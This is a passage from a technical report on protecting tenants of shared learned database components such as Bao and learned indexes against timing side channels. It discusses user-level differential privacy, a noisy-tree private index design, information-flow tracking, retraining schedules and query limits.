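Differential privacy usually covers a program's output but not its running time. In *On User-Level Differential Privacy and Timing Attacks*, Ghazi and Ratliff extend the definition to cover output and running time together, and ask when a program can satisfy it for all the data a user has contributed. This is difficult for a program that counts the users in a log, for example. Adding one user changes the count by only one, but the program takes much longer to read the log if that user has a million records.

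They prove that when users may contribute any number of records, no program can guarantee this kind of privacy and remain accurate on every dataset. This holds even for a looser guarantee with δ above zero, and even if the program only needs to be accurate on datasets without heavy users. Discarding a heavy user's surplus records does not help, because the program must still read them to decide which to discard. If there is a public limit on each user's records, however, any program whose output is private can be converted into one whose running time is also private, with an arbitrarily small loss.

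For a shared optimizer, this suggests capping the number of queries each tenant can add to the log, for example at 20 per window. Birch's heavy use would then not lengthen the training run. The provider should also retrain at fixed times of day. Bao retrains after a set number of queries, so a tenant who noticed when plans changed could estimate how busy the other tenants had been.

### Private learned indexes

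Making a learned index's model private is not enough to protect the stored keys. Each lookup also searches the real keys, so the model's privacy guarantee does not cover Alder's latencies. Bao's past queries are easier to protect because, once Bao has chosen a plan, the plan's running time does not depend on the query log.

*Differentially Private Learned Indexes* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposes an index that avoids this problem, although it is designed against a different attacker. The database keeps its data encrypted and decrypts them only inside an enclave, a protected part of the cloud provider's machine. The provider runs the system as agreed but watches which parts of memory the enclave reads. To reveal nothing, the enclave would have to read the whole table for every query. A private index lets it read a small part, while limiting what the provider can learn about any one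 row.

The standard way to train a private model is to limit how much each training example can change the parameters, then add enough random noise to hide any one example. This works badly for an index because its training examples are keys paired with positions. One new order in March raises the position of every later order by one, so a single row can change every example in a training batch, and the noise has to grow with the batch size. Du and colleagues calculate that the resulting errors would be worse than those of older private indexes that use no learning.

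They add the noise before training instead:

1. They build a binary tree over the N possible key values. Each leaf counts the rows with one value, and each higher node counts the rows in the range below it.
2. They add random noise to every count. One row affects only about log₂ N counts, so noise of scale (log₂ N)/ε is enough.
3. They calculate each key's position by adding up at most log₂ N noisy counts, and adjust the results so that positions never decrease from one key to the next.
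4. They fit line segments to these noisy positions, much as the PGM-index does with exact ones. This step needs no further noise.

The errors in the counts partly cancel, so the error in a position grows only as (log N)^1.5/ε, where N is the number of possible keys. For a million possible keys and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 in each count and about 126 positions in the sum of 20 counts. Adding noise directly to the positions would require a noise scale of about a million, because one row can change every position.

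During a lookup, the enclave reads the whole predicted range plus a safety margin on each side. The amount it reads depends only on the noisy index, and with high probability the lookup misses no matching row. With the smallest margin the design allows, a lookup in this example reads about 180 irrelevant rows, plus more to cover the error of the line segments. The index uses 128 bits per segment, so 1,000 segments take up 16 kilobytes, compared with 8 megabytes for an older design that stores a noisy position for each of the million keys. These figures come from proved bounds, not from measurements on a running database.

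A shared database could use the same method against Alder, as long as it always read the full range instead of stopping when it found the row. The design protects individual rows but does not hide whether a given key exists. It also assumes the data never change, and every rebuild on new data would weaken the guarantee further.

The noise would not hide Birch's sale either. If the sale brought in 100,000 orders in one week, an error of 126 positions would be tiny compared with the jump, and Alder could still see which week was busy. To hide all 100,000 orders as a single unit, the noise would have to be 100,000 times larger, or more than 12 million positions. An index that inaccurate would be useless for most tables. A provider that wants to hide one tenant's key distribution from another should give each tenant its own index.

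### Tracking information flow

Information-flow tracking labels each value in a program with the tenants whose data influenced it. When the program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both, and the system can block any result with Birch's label from reaching Alder. In PostgreSQL, such a check might have caught the flaws in the cardinality estimator.

Simple information-flow tracking fails for a shared model, much as permission checks do, because every parameter ends up with every tenant's label. The system must then either withhold the model from everyone or exempt it from the tracking rules. A provider can still use the labels to identify which components carry information between tenants, and an exemption is easier to justify for a model trained with differential privacy.

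An information-flow tracker must label durations as well as values. Wei and colleagues list six papers that use information-flow methods against side channels without covering a program's total running time. Askarov and colleagues report that their padding combines well with information-flow control, so a provider could use labels to find the sensitive queries and pad only those.

### Retraining less often and limiting queries

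If a provider retrains Bao after every 2,000 queries instead of every 100, each query has one chance to influence a network rather than about 20. Because Bao samples its training data at random, about 37% of the queries that ran only once would never be used in training. But each network also stays in use longer, which gives Alder more time to study it and makes tenants' plans slower to adapt when the data change. Rebuilding a learned index less often does not protect stored keys, and it can make traces of deleted keys last longer.

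Query limits work only against attacks that need many timings. At 10 queries a second, the 5.2 million timings estimated for the learned index would take six days, during which other tenants' insertions would probably change the index. But if Alder can look up 1,000 keys in one query, a few queries might be enough, so the limit has to count lookups. Such a limit would also slow down honest tenants who load large reports.

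Limiting the number of measurements does almost nothing to stop attacks based on a program's total running time when those times differ greatly. In their browser test, Wei and colleagues needed 12 timings to identify websites with more than 90% accuracy, whereas attacks through shared caches and memory traffic needed more than 1,000 observations. A change of plan in Bao, or a stored plan in LimeQO, may be detectable from a single query.
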